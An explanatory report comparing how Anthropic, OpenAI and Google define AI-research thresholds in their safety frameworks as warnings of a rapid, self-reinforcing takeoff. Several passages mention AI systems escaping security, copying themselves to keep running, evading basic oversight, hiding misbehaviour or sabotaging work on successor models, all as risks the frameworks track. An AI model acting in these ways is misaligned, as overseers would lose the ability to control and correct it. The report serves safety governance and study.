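# Automated AI research thresholds as warnings of a rapid takeoff

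## Why AI research became a safety threshold

The companies that build the most capable AI systems publish safety frameworks, which list abilities that would make a future system dangerous and promise protective steps if a system acquires one. Most of these abilities could be used to harm people directly. For example, a model might coach someone through making a biological weapon, or break into well-defended computers with no human operator. Developers also track the ability to do AI research, which means designing, training and testing other AI systems, even though it has no obvious victim. An AI research threshold is a level in a developer's framework based on how far AI can automate this work or speed it up. The fear is that AI will help build better AI, which will help even more, until capabilities rise too fast for the people in charge of safety to keep up.

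### How AI research works, and where AI helps

Developers train an AI model by running a program that uses an enormous body of text and other data to adjust the model's weights, which are billions of numbers. The largest training runs use thousands of specialised chips. Much of AI research is a search for changes that will improve the next training run, and researchers usually test these changes at small scale before risking them in a large run.

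*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into stages. Researchers first come up with ideas and choose which to test, since they can't test them all. They then design an experiment, which means writing and debugging code and collecting or generating data. Running the experiment can be as simple as starting the program, but in a large run someone has to spread the work over many machines, watch for signs of failure and step in, relying partly on rules of thumb. Researchers then use the results to come up with the next idea.

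Of these stages, AI help is furthest along in writing code. There is less evidence that it helps with choosing ideas, though Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and in some cases beat human experts. They found little data on whether AI helps much with troubleshooting a big training run.

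If a model writes research code well, its developer can try more ideas each month, and a few of the extra ideas will work and improve the next model. That model writes even better code and may choose better experiments too. The developer can also add to the effect by running as many copies as its chips allow, around the clock. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of Forethought, a non-profit research group, suggested that the top human researchers behind the biggest advances might number only in the "double digits". A company with AI as good as those researchers could run thousands or even millions of copies.

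None of this guarantees that the loop will speed up. Experiments need chips, and hiring more researchers does not increase the supply of them. Companies also take time to fit new tools into their work. Chan and colleagues think at least some speed-up is plausible but say the evidence for the more dramatic scenarios is limited.

The usual name for the loop, recursive self-improvement, causes a good deal of confusion because companies use it both for AI that assists human researchers and for AI that builds its successor alone. The Associated Press described the two uses in September 2026, in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously*. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, pointed out that the assisted kind is years old, since people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. None of the companies in the article claimed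 to have the fully autonomous kind. Anthropic said that its model Claude "led" 26% of its model research and development, meaning that Claude could complete most of a given task from a general instruction, with humans supervising.

### From Good's argument to the frameworks of 2023

Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines, once started, would soon outstrip human powers (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, described how this might happen. Good (1962) imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers would scale it up, at increasing cost, to the latent intelligence of a baby and then of a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine.

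Three years later, Good (1965) condensed this into a deduction in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

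"Unquestionably" is too strong. The premises imply that the machine could design a better one, but not how long each round would take or whether the gains would shrink from one round to the next.

Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat notes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that writers who quote the famous passage almost always leave out both the survival claim and the condition. Good also expected an earlier stage, in which people and machines would do the best intellectual work in very close partnership. He wrote little about that stage, which is the one developers now have to judge.

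The idea entered company policy in 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published on 26 September, proposed that developers keep their protective measures ahead of their systems' dangerous capabilities. The group had already helped Anthropic (2023) write the first such policy, which took effect on 19 September. OpenAI followed on 18 December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* describes as having a similar structure but new terminology.

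Anthropic's autonomy criterion for its next level of danger was whether a model showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running if nobody intervened to stop it, rather than whether it could do AI research. OpenAI did include AI research, under "model autonomy", one of four kinds of risk it rated on a scale from low to critical. A model would reach High if it could work in a company's production code to carry out open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks that would be a significant step towards self-improvement. It could reach Critical in several ways, including escaping from OpenAI's security or conducting AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and validating a way to double how efficiently a system uses computing power.

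OpenAI's stated reason for the Critical level was that a model that could do this might set off an intelligence explosion. In a footnote, it described this as a runaway cycle in which a system improves itself and so becomes capable of more improvements. It warned, without giving figures, that a concentrated burst of gains "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react to them". The concern is that people would have too little time to respond, even if the system were not hostile and did not excel at anything in particular besides AI research.

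OpenAI was more guarded about the High level. It wrote that a model at that level would immediately speed up research, but that the improvements might be "bounded or evolutionary rather than revolutionary" and the model would still depend on access to computing power. So in 2023 OpenAI already distinguished faster research from a runaway process, and tied the runaway process only to the level above High.

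### If-then commitments

These frameworks share a form that Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop it, explained in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if an AI model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place, and if necessary the developer delays release or development until they are.

In his example, capability X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. A developer with such a model may release it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and may store the weights only where terrorists are highly unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot do this should not deploy or keep the model.

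If-then commitments appealed partly because people could agree to them while disagreeing sharply about whether AI that dangerous was close or very far off. Someone who expects it soon can expect safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never come has agreed to little more than some testing. The commitment also gives test designers a target and lets a company plan ahead for protections that are slow to build. OpenAI (2023) said it forecasts risks in advance because measures such as stronger security take time to put in place. Tests can rarely catch the moment when a model acquires a capability, so Karnofsky suggests requiring the protections once results indicate that the capability is near.

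Google DeepMind adopted the same approach with its Critical Capability Levels, the levels at which a model may pose a severe risk unless the company mitigates it. In the version Karnofsky discussed, the company still chose the protections for each level case by case.

Anthropic acknowledged that it could not sensibly write rules for systems nobody had built, and likened the difficulty to "building the airplane while flying it". So it defined the safety level of its current models and the next level up, and promised to define the tests for the level after that before it trained any model that reached the next level. Planning one level ahead gets harder as models advance through the levels faster, which might happen if AI research is successfully automated.

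### A threshold for pace

An if-then commitment pairs a dangerous capability with the protections it would require. This works for weapons and hacking because the kind of harm is known, and it determines the protections: stop the model from giving dangerous answers, and stop thieves from taking its weights. The approach suits AI research less well. A model that finds a better training method does no direct harm, but it makes other AI capabilities, including dangerous ones, arrive sooner.

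Suppose a developer expects a model with dangerous weapons knowledge in two years and needs eighteen months to build the protections. If progress doubles in speed, the model arrives in one year and the protections come six months late, unless work on them has sped up as well. Faster progress would also leave less time to prepare for hacking, job losses and AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Davidson told Transformer that he thinks it is most important to go slowly when the most extreme risks are emerging.

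Chan and colleagues give two reasons why safety research and institutions might not speed up as much as AI capabilities. First, safety is harder to measure than capability, particularly if AI systems hide their misbehaviour, and research with no clear measure of success may be harder to automate. Second, institutions work on human timescales. Displaced workers need time to retrain, and governments need time to understand a technology before they can regulate it well. However, AI could also speed up defensive work, and rapid progress could push governments to act. OpenAI argued in September 2026 that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher, but added, according to the Los Angeles Times, that it could not assume progress in safety would keep pace.

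It is also less obvious what a developer should do once a model crosses this threshold. Training a model to refuse certain requests from the public is some defence against would-be weapon makers, but it does nothing about internal deployment, a developer's use of a model for its own work, often before or without public release. Most of the speed-up in AI research would come from internal deployment.

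### What would count as a warning

Disputes about these thresholds easily get confused because "faster research" can mean several things. A productivity gain is how much more one researcher or team produces with AI help. A speed-up is the rate of AI progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period, so 2x means two years of earlier progress in one. The productivity gain is usually larger. For example, if a ten-week project has four weeks of coding and six of waiting on experiments, and AI cuts the coding to one week, the coders have a productivity gain of 4x. The project still takes seven weeks, and if every project were like this, progress would run at about 1.4x the earlier rate.

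A rapid takeoff is a period in which the feedback makes capabilities rise so fast that years of progress take months or less. For example, three years of progress in three months would be a 12x speed-up.

The foreseeable period lasts as long as people can name the main hazards of the next systems well enough to prepare for them. OpenAI could still do this in 2023, at least for weapons and hacking. That year it wrote scales for dangers that Karnofsky still considered beyond the best models in September 2024. OpenAI also set up a process to look for "unknown unknowns", risks missing from its list. The foreseeable period ends once the most important hazards are unknown unknowns.

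Chan and colleagues class test scores as a leading indicator, one that appears before a change, because a model that can replicate published machine-learning papers in a test might later do such work inside a company. They concede that such scores can show automation getting closer without showing how far off it is. One common score is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In early 2026, when they wrote, the most advanced model completed 70-minute tasks 80% of the time. Another measure is a capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model.

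A count of the defects that slipped past review in AI-written code is a lagging indicator, meaning that it shows a change only after the change has been under way for some time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that reviews of past defects also provide no clear threshold at which a company would know that automation had gone too far.

An AI research threshold could fail as a warning of a rapid takeoff in two ways. The developer might reach it, or notice that it has reached it, only when people can no longer foresee the hazards of the next systems. Or the developer might notice in time but carry on as before.

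## What the developers' thresholds say

Developers define AI research thresholds by three quantities: how much research work AI could take over, how much it helps human researchers, and how fast AI is improving. These may not rise together. AI might be able to do most of a company's research while a chip shortage keeps progress at its old pace. The pace of progress might also double while people still make every important decision.

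The definitions also change, sometimes within weeks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, its fifth version in under five months. Google DeepMind's levels are in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April 2026. OpenAI's definitions are the oldest, dating from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), issued on 15 April 2025. OpenAI was still rating models against the High level in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November 2026.

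### Work that AI could take over

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had a threshold for AI that could copy itself and keep running, but none for AI research. Version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on 15 October, turned the old threshold into a "checkpoint". A model that reached it would get more testing but would not automatically need stronger protections. Version 2.0 also added a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development. Anthropic explained that rapid and unpredictable advances might outpace its ability to evaluate new risks, and that AI that could automate AI research might soon automate research in other fields too.

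Version 2.1 (31 March 2025) split the new threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research work. It would reach the higher level if it could cause a "dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling, which is the combined growth in computing power and in how efficiently developers use it.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Because of this difficulty, Anthropic had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

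Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0 and left out the entry-level AI research threshold, AI R&D-4, just as the company was finding it hard to show that its models were below it. In 2025, Anthropic had explained that the main danger at AI R&D-4 was AI systems sabotaging work inside the company. Version 3.0 has a separate threshold for that danger, based on how heavily people rely on the AI systems, what the systems can access and how capable they are of subterfuge, not on how much research they can do. Anthropic also wrote that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured AI research thresholds, but as of version 3.4 it had not added any.

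Anthropic replaced its entry-level threshold with a much more demanding one. Since version 3.1, of 2 April 2026, the threshold can be reached in either of two ways. The first requires Anthropic's models to be able to fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $4 billion a year would qualify, even if Anthropic had not replaced anyone.

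Google has a similar level for machine learning (ML) research, called ML R&D automation level 1. A model reaches it if it can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google that focuses on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost, so the $4 billion models in the example would probably not qualify. Google's level is also narrower in one respect, because it covers only teams that work on capabilities, while Anthropic counts all its research scientists and engineers.

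OpenAI has a threshold of this kind within its Critical level, which it describes as recursive self-improvement, meaning fully automated AI research and development. One of the two signs it names is the existence of a "superhuman research-scientist agent". OpenAI calls this a leading indicator, presumably because a company could have such an agent before the agent had sped up progress much. It does not say whether "superhuman" means better than the best scientists or only typical ones, or whether the agent must be better at every part of research or only most of it.

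Two other large developers, Amazon and Microsoft, have also counted AI research as a dangerous capability. Amazon's February 2025 framework set a threshold for AI that could replace human researchers and fully automate the research, development and deployment of the most capable models. In the same month, Microsoft listed AI research among the expert-level tasks that a model with "advanced autonomy" could complete. Meta's February 2025 framework and xAI's August 2025 framework had no AI research threshold. Meta's covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while xAI's covered misuse and loss of human control.

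### Help given to researchers

OpenAI's High level is the only current threshold that depends on how much AI helps people. A model meets it if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what they could do in 2024. Because the baseline is fixed, the threshold does not rise as researchers get used to newer AI tools.

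This is a productivity gain, so it can be large while overall progress barely speeds up. In the earlier example of the ten-week project, the help might well match an engineer's, yet the whole project went only about 1.4 times as fast.

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, treated AI research as part of "model autonomy". In version 2, OpenAI gave self-improvement its own category because it posed the distinct risk of a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities that would be hard to track and might have severe, hard-to-predict consequences. OpenAI treats the High threshold as an early milestone, at which self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate".

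OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra has reached this milestone, while GPT-6.2 Sol, which it released at the same time, has not. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's account of its tests. In one, the model had to work out what went wrong in failed OpenAI experiments from their code and logs. In another, it had to write a small program that ran a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than an existing version. Three more tests covered training a small language model in less time, improving an already trained model within a fixed budget, and building models for machine-learning competitions.

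None of these tests directly measures how much more OpenAI's researchers get done, so someone has to judge whether the scores mean the model helps as much as giving every researcher a good engineer. thezvi thinks the tests are good enough for this judgment if OpenAI combines them with its experience of using the model internally. In its announcement, OpenAI called Astra the first model it was "deploying externally" that met High, which leaves open whether an unreleased model had met it earlier.

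### How fast AI is improving

The second way to reach Anthropic's threshold is a doubling in the speed of AI progress. The company has reworded this criterion twice since February 2026, and the changes affect when a model would meet it.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 24 February 2026, set the threshold at Anthropic determining that a model could "compress" two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Most of those years came before AI systems could do much useful research. This wording required the speed-up to come from AI, but Anthropic did not say how it would separate the model's contribution from that of extra staff or chips.

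Readers also pointed out that the sentence could mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic acknowledged the ambiguity and clarified in version 3.1 that it meant the rate of progress. As the company noted, doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

In Anthropic's example of what doubling means, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power as the year before and find methods that get three times as much out of it, for a ninefold gain in effective scale. These gains multiply, so two normal years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), which a developer progressing at double speed would have to achieve in one year. An 18-fold gain would equal only about 1.3 years of normal progress. Anthropic does not name the measure it would use for AI capabilities as a whole. If it used an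 index where normal progress adds the same number of points each year, doubling would mean adding twice as many points.

Version 3.1 also replaced the baseline, which had been the pace of progress in 2018–2024, with the pace Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions". It would also have to be plausible that the doubling was substantially due to the automation of research or engineering, rather than to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. On its website, Anthropic described the update as minor and said that it did not significantly change the substance of the policy. That is hard to accept for this threshold, because people can estimate the 2018–2024 pace from past models but can only guess what the pace would be without AI. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic conceded that the new definition involved "some substantive changes",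 which it made to better reflect its underlying intent.

With the new baseline, the threshold could have been crossed even if progress had not sped up. Suppose the fastest sustained progress before AI began to contribute was 10 points a year on some index. The easy discoveries then run out, and people working without AI would manage only 5 points a year. If AI help keeps progress at 10 points, the pace is double what it would have been without AI, so Anthropic could have had to treat the threshold as crossed under version 3.1.

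Anthropic dealt with this case in version 3.4. Progress must now be double the pace expected without significant AI help, and double the fastest pace Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. In the example, progress would have to reach 20 points a year. If a bigger supply of chips would have raised the pace to 15 points without AI help, progress would have to reach 30. Anthropic says it made the change because there may be a strong argument for expecting the pace to stay steady if AI only offsets a slowdown. It wants the threshold to mark "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", which it admits has been difficult to define.

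Anthropic also made the threshold harder to reach by changing another part of the definition in version 3.4. Under version 3.1, it was enough that a continuation of the trend "could" lead to even greater acceleration, but now this has to seem likely. The evidence still only has to make it plausible that AI caused the doubling. The company also would not have to wait for a full year of results, because the threshold also counts as crossed if it expects a doubling that it has not yet seen.

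The second sign of OpenAI's Critical level, which OpenAI calls a lagging indicator, is a test of speed. The model must cause a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3, in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that such a step took about 20 weeks in 2024. The company must also be able to keep up this pace "for several months". It does not say how many, but three months would bring 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate. People disagree about whether such a late signal is of much use as a warning.

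OpenAI defines full automation as either the superhuman agent or the fivefold speed-up. Oddly, this means a model that caused the speed-up would count as having fully automated AI research even if people were still choosing the experiments.

Google gives no figure. A model reaches Google's other level for AI research, ML R&D acceleration level 1, if Google or someone else has used it to accelerate AI development and AI progress has substantially accelerated from "historical rates" as a result. The framework does not specify which years count as historical, how large an acceleration is substantial or how long it has to last. It does require that use of the model caused the acceleration and that the acceleration has already happened, so a forecast would not be enough.

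Google may use information about its own progress, as well as tests of its models, to judge whether it is near either level. For weapons and hacking, it has to allow for outsiders who might work harder than its own testers to draw out a model's abilities. But it does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than Google does.

In version 3.1, Google also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are meant to catch significant risks that appear before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. They do not include an earlier warning of faster AI research. The one that Google groups with AI research concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it if it can discover and use enough about its own situation, and evade basic oversight well enough, that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. A model could reach this level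 without speeding up research.

Google has another form of early warning for its Critical Capability Levels, "alert thresholds" based on test results and expert opinion. These are meant to show that a model may reach one of the levels before the next full assessment. If progress gets so fast that the safety margin no longer looks adequate, Google may test more often or move the thresholds. The framework gives no figures for them either.

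### The definitions side by side

The table covers the current thresholds of the three developers with the most detailed definitions.

| Threshold | What it measures | Baseline | How long it must last | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: full substitution | Work AI could replace | All of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | Not stated | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
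| Anthropic: dramatic acceleration | Speed of progress (2x, seen or expected) | The pace expected without significant AI help, or the fastest past pace without it, whichever is higher | Not stated; the past pace must cover at least three model generations | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI: High | Help given to researchers | The same researchers in 2024 | Not stated | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
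| OpenAI: Critical, leading indicator | Work AI could replace | Human research scientists | Not stated | As for High |
| OpenAI: Critical, lagging indicator | Speed of progress (5x) | Equivalent progress in 2024 | "Several months" | As for High |
| Google: acceleration level 1 | Speed of progress (no figure) | "Historical rates", with no years given | Not stated | An internal governance body |
| Google: automation level 1 | Work AI could replace | Any Google team that works on AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost | Not stated | An internal governance body |

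At all three companies, the developer's own staff decide whether a threshold has been crossed. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, approve a regular Risk Report that must discuss whether the company believes it has crossed its thresholds. They then send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. The trust can ask for an outside review. Otherwise, Anthropic must get one only if it has both concluded that a model crosses the AI research threshold and cut so much from the public report that readers could not properly assess its conclusions.

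OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs. Senior leadership accepts or rejects its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Google refers only to "the appropriate governance function", which may consult outside experts.

### A company at 2.5 times its earlier pace

Suppose a company's AI has been improving at 2.5 times its earlier pace for four months, so it has made as much progress as it would have made in ten months at the earlier pace. AI writes most of the code and is the main reason for the speed-up, but people still choose which research to do because they are better at it. For simplicity, suppose also that the earlier pace was both the company's pace in 2024 and its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed, and that the company would still be progressing at that pace without AI.

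This company almost certainly meets OpenAI's High level, which requires AI to help as much as giving each researcher one good engineer would. The definition doesn't include a rate of progress, but one good engineer per researcher would probably not make overall progress 2.5 times as fast, so the company's AI must be providing at least that much help.

A company whose AI speeds up research 2.5x while people still choose the experiments does not meet either part of OpenAI's Critical threshold. The first part requires a superhuman research scientist, which would not need people to choose its experiments. The second requires a fivefold speed-up. At 2.5x, a step that took 20 weeks in 2024 would take eight, compared with four in OpenAI's example. The company could continue at 2.5x for years without meeting the fivefold test.

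It probably meets Google's acceleration level, since most people would call 2.5x a substantial acceleration. Google could reasonably say, though, that four months is too short to judge. It does not meet Google's automation level, because choosing what to work on is part of a research team's job.

Anthropic's threshold is the hardest to judge. The company fails the full-substitution test for the same reason it fails Google's automation level. Its progress so far has been more than twice the normal pace, and it would need to average only 1.75x for the remaining eight months to complete two years of normal progress within the year. AI is plausibly the main cause. The threshold also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. If each new model is speeding up work on the next, the trend probably meets this condition, and the company has crossed the threshold. If the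 whole gain came from a single switch to AI coding tools and the pace has since levelled off at 2.5x, the company probably has not crossed it.

The result also depends on the simplifying assumptions. Suppose the company had bought many more chips and would have progressed at 1.5 times its earlier pace even without AI. Its AI would then account for a speed-up of only about 1.7x, too little to meet Anthropic's current threshold. The same would be true if the company had once sustained 1.5 times its 2024 pace before AI contributed much. In both cases, the company would probably still meet OpenAI's High level, because that level does not depend on the overall pace.

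Now suppose the company's AI becomes as good as its researchers at every part of their jobs, including choosing experiments, at a similar cost, but a chip shortage keeps progress at exactly 2.5x. The company would then meet Anthropic's test of full substitution and Google's automation level, even though its AI was improving no faster than before.

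## The view that the thresholds give warning in time

The company in the last example had already crossed some thresholds when it was working at 2.5 times its earlier pace and people still chose its experiments. People who think the thresholds give useful warning say this is how they should work, because the company learns what is happening while it can still prepare. Tom Davidson made the fullest case for this view in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, the same month Anthropic's first policy took effect. Lewis Ho, Rohin Shah and their colleagues built a similar idea into the first version of Google's framework in May 2024.

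None of them ruled out a rapid takeoff. In *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Davidson called it "a real possibility". He argued that developers could see it coming if they measured the right things and agreed beforehand when to stop.

### The argument from gradual automation

Davidson expected AI to speed up AI research gradually. He noted in 2023 that AI was already helping in minor ways, such as completing programmers' code and assisting with chip design. He expected each generation to help more, until AI could do all the intellectual work of a company's researchers. If he is right, a developer can set a threshold partway through this progression. The developer can also extrapolate, because if each new model has sped up research a little, the next will probably speed it up a little more.

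Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes something like this middle stage. Google found that AI was automating some parts of the company's AI research, with humans still involved, but that research as a whole had not sped up significantly.

The speed-up would also begin inside companies that can observe it. A developer can track how much computing power it needs to reach a given result, test its models on typical research tasks, and run trials in which only some employees get a new model. Outsiders can observe much less. Davidson pointed out that a rival can roughly estimate how many chips a company has, but can't see how good its unpublished algorithms are. He also thought that AI might transform AI research before other fields, in which case the developer would notice before almost anyone else.

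A threshold based on pace also covers hazards that nobody has listed. Davidson thought it hard to predict which dangerous abilities a new model would have. He suggested extreme powers of persuasion, new kinds of weapon and unexpected coordination between AI systems as possibilities, and assumed there would be others that nobody had thought of. He also feared that methods of controlling AI would start to fail at about the same time, because people would no longer understand what the systems were doing. A company that slows down when the pace of progress doubles gains time to deal with all of these. Google makes a related point in its current framework, calling the ability to do AI research a "cross-cutting risk factor" that could lead to severe harm by several routes.

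Finally, a doubling or tripling is far below the speeds people fear most. Davidson's "very scary scenario" was a tenfold speed-up in software progress, meaning all improvement in AI that does not come from using more computing power. He cited figures from the research organisation Epoch AI showing that training algorithms had been getting about 2.5 times as efficient each year. Ten years of such gains in a single year would make them 10,000 times as efficient. He compared this to going from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) almost to GPT-4 (2023), but starting from AI that could already do the work of the best researchers.

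### Forethought's 3x threshold

Davidson (2025) turned the argument into a proposal for developers' frameworks in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, a research note for Forethought that he described as rough. He wanted developers to treat it as a dangerous capability if AI could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–2023.

Suppose that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability used to halve every 12 months. If progress becomes three times as fast, the requirement halves every four months, so after a year the developer needs an eighth as much. Davidson likened this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year with no extra computing power for training. Methods for getting more out of a trained model would also improve three times as fast, as would the efficiency of running it.

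An eightfold gain is much smaller than a 10,000-fold one, but Davidson called it dangerous for two reasons. First, AI would probably have to automate more than 75% of research tasks to produce a 3x speed-up, so the year's gains would build on AI that was already extremely capable. Second, progress might get much faster soon afterwards.

AI has to do a large share of the tasks to make research three times as fast. If AI did two-thirds of the work on every project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, projects would take a third as long, which is a 3x speed-up. Since AI also takes time, and experiments have to wait for chips, the share would have to be higher than two-thirds.

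Davidson's 3x is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 2x, because Anthropic's figure also includes growth in computing power. The table starts from Anthropic's example of ninefold growth in a normal year and shows the effect of faster software progress if computing power keeps tripling each year.

| Pace of software progress | Yearly gain from better methods | Yearly gain including computing power | Overall pace |
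|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 3-fold | 9-fold | 1x |
| 2x | 9-fold | 27-fold | 1.5x |
| 3x | 27-fold | 81-fold | 2x |
| 10x | 59,049-fold | 177,147-fold | 5.5x |

On these assumptions, Davidson's dangerous level is the same as Anthropic's doubling, and both are well short of his tenfold scenario. A company would meet OpenAI's fivefold test for its Critical level only when software progress was running at about nine times its old pace, which is not far short of that scenario. So the claim that the triggers are far below takeoff speeds is fair for Anthropic's threshold, but not for OpenAI's fivefold test.

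Davidson wanted developers to act before they reached 3x, on either of two warning signs. One is that the pace of software progress has already doubled, plausibly because of AI. By his measure, the company has made three years of progress, at the 2020–2023 pace, in 18 months or less. He chose such a long period so that a brief lucky streak would be less likely to trigger the warning. He also wanted companies to measure their progress every two months. If AI is very likely to be the cause, a year of progress in six months is enough. If the cause is unclear, the company should pause while it finds out.

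This sign fails if a new model speeds up research very suddenly, so the other warning sign is that AI can do many research tasks by itself. The test only has to rule out a large speed-up, not predict its size. For example, a company might give a model ten research tasks and argue that a model unable to do five of them could not speed up progress dramatically. If a model passed but the company doubted that it would make much difference, Davidson would have the company pause, let a few employees try the model, and measure how much more they got done. If the company then decided to continue, it would review the decision every month for six months and set a new test that would trigger another pause.

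On seeing either sign, a developer would stop developing AI unless it already had strong protections. Davidson gave priority to three:

- Security that can keep a well-resourced state from stealing the model, and that also holds against the company's own best AI.
- Training, restrictions and monitoring that together prevent AI with goals its makers did not intend from sabotaging the development of its successors.
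- A responsible outside organisation that must approve high-stakes decisions, including any decision to improve capabilities rapidly. Besides improving the decisions, this would reassure rivals that nobody was secretly racing ahead.

He also proposed speed limits. Each company would work out how fast it could safely advance with its current procedures and promise not to go faster, unless keeping the promise would leave it behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. He was least sure about his idea that companies should use more than twice as much computing power for running AI to solve alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) as for running AI to improve capabilities.

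### Google's safety buffer

A developer also has to test often enough to notice that a threshold is near. Google planned for this in version 1.0 of its framework. In that version, a model would reach the first AI research level if, for example, it could triple the pace of algorithmic progress at a leading company.

Google aimed to test its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute, a single measure that combines computing power with model size, the amount of data and the quality of the algorithms. It would also test them after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. The tests would be easier than the Critical Capability Level itself, because Google wanted to be confident that a model would pass them before it came within a safety buffer of a sixfold rise in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress, from that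 level.

Suppose a model reaches the level at 36 units of effective compute. The tests must then be easy enough for any model with 6 units to pass. If Google tests the model at 5 units, it may fail. At the next round, at 30 units, it passes. The buffer therefore ensures that a warning comes before the level, but not long before, since effective compute here has to grow by only another fifth to reach it.

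If a model passed the tests before the protections were ready, Google said it would pause further deployment or development, or take other steps, such as designing more precise tests.

Because the tests are tied to effective compute, they become more frequent as progress speeds up. At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example, a sixfold rise takes about ten months, and at double that pace it takes five. But engineers would also have half as long between rounds to build the protections.

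Good tests were also hard to design. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind said in July 2024 that the company's tests were still too easy for a pass to justify drastic action. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Phuong (2024) added that there was very little research on how to predict when models would start to pass a test that a model had failed. Her team was trying to measure how much help a model needed to finish a task, hoping that this would fall steadily enough to forecast. She also reported that a few weeks of trying to get better performance from a model had raised scores by about 30%. A safety buffer therefore has to allow for both abilities that testers have not yet found in the current model and progress in the next one.

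Google no longer commits to any testing interval. Under version 3.1, it does a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, then runs lighter checks on later versions to decide whether they need a full assessment too. Google has replaced the sixfold buffer with alert thresholds set "marginally earlier" than the Critical Capability Levels. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google works out how close the model is to the Critical Capability Level and draws up a response. If Google decides that the level is still distant and the risks are acceptable, the response may include changing the alert threshold.

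This lets Google adapt as it learns, but outsiders cannot tell how much warning to expect. Testing before release also suits weapons better than AI research, because the feedback in AI research would begin with internal use. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) partly addressed this by extending Google's safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach the advanced AI research levels. But those reviews start only once a model has reached a level, so they cannot replace testing early enough.

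### How long the warning has to be

The argument depends most heavily on automation being gradual. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay about Davidson's earlier work, describes the alternative, in which a single insight takes AI from far below human level to human level or beyond, with nothing in between. No threshold based on pace would give warning of that. Only the test of research tasks might, and only if it was designed well enough that any model able to transform research would pass it.

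Even if automation is gradual, some thresholds come too late. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate a 60% chance that, once AI can fully automate AI research, the resulting explosion would compress more than three years of progress into one. If that is about right, Anthropic's test of full substitution is too close to the danger to give much warning by itself, and the warning has to come from thresholds that a company crosses while AI is still only helping with research.

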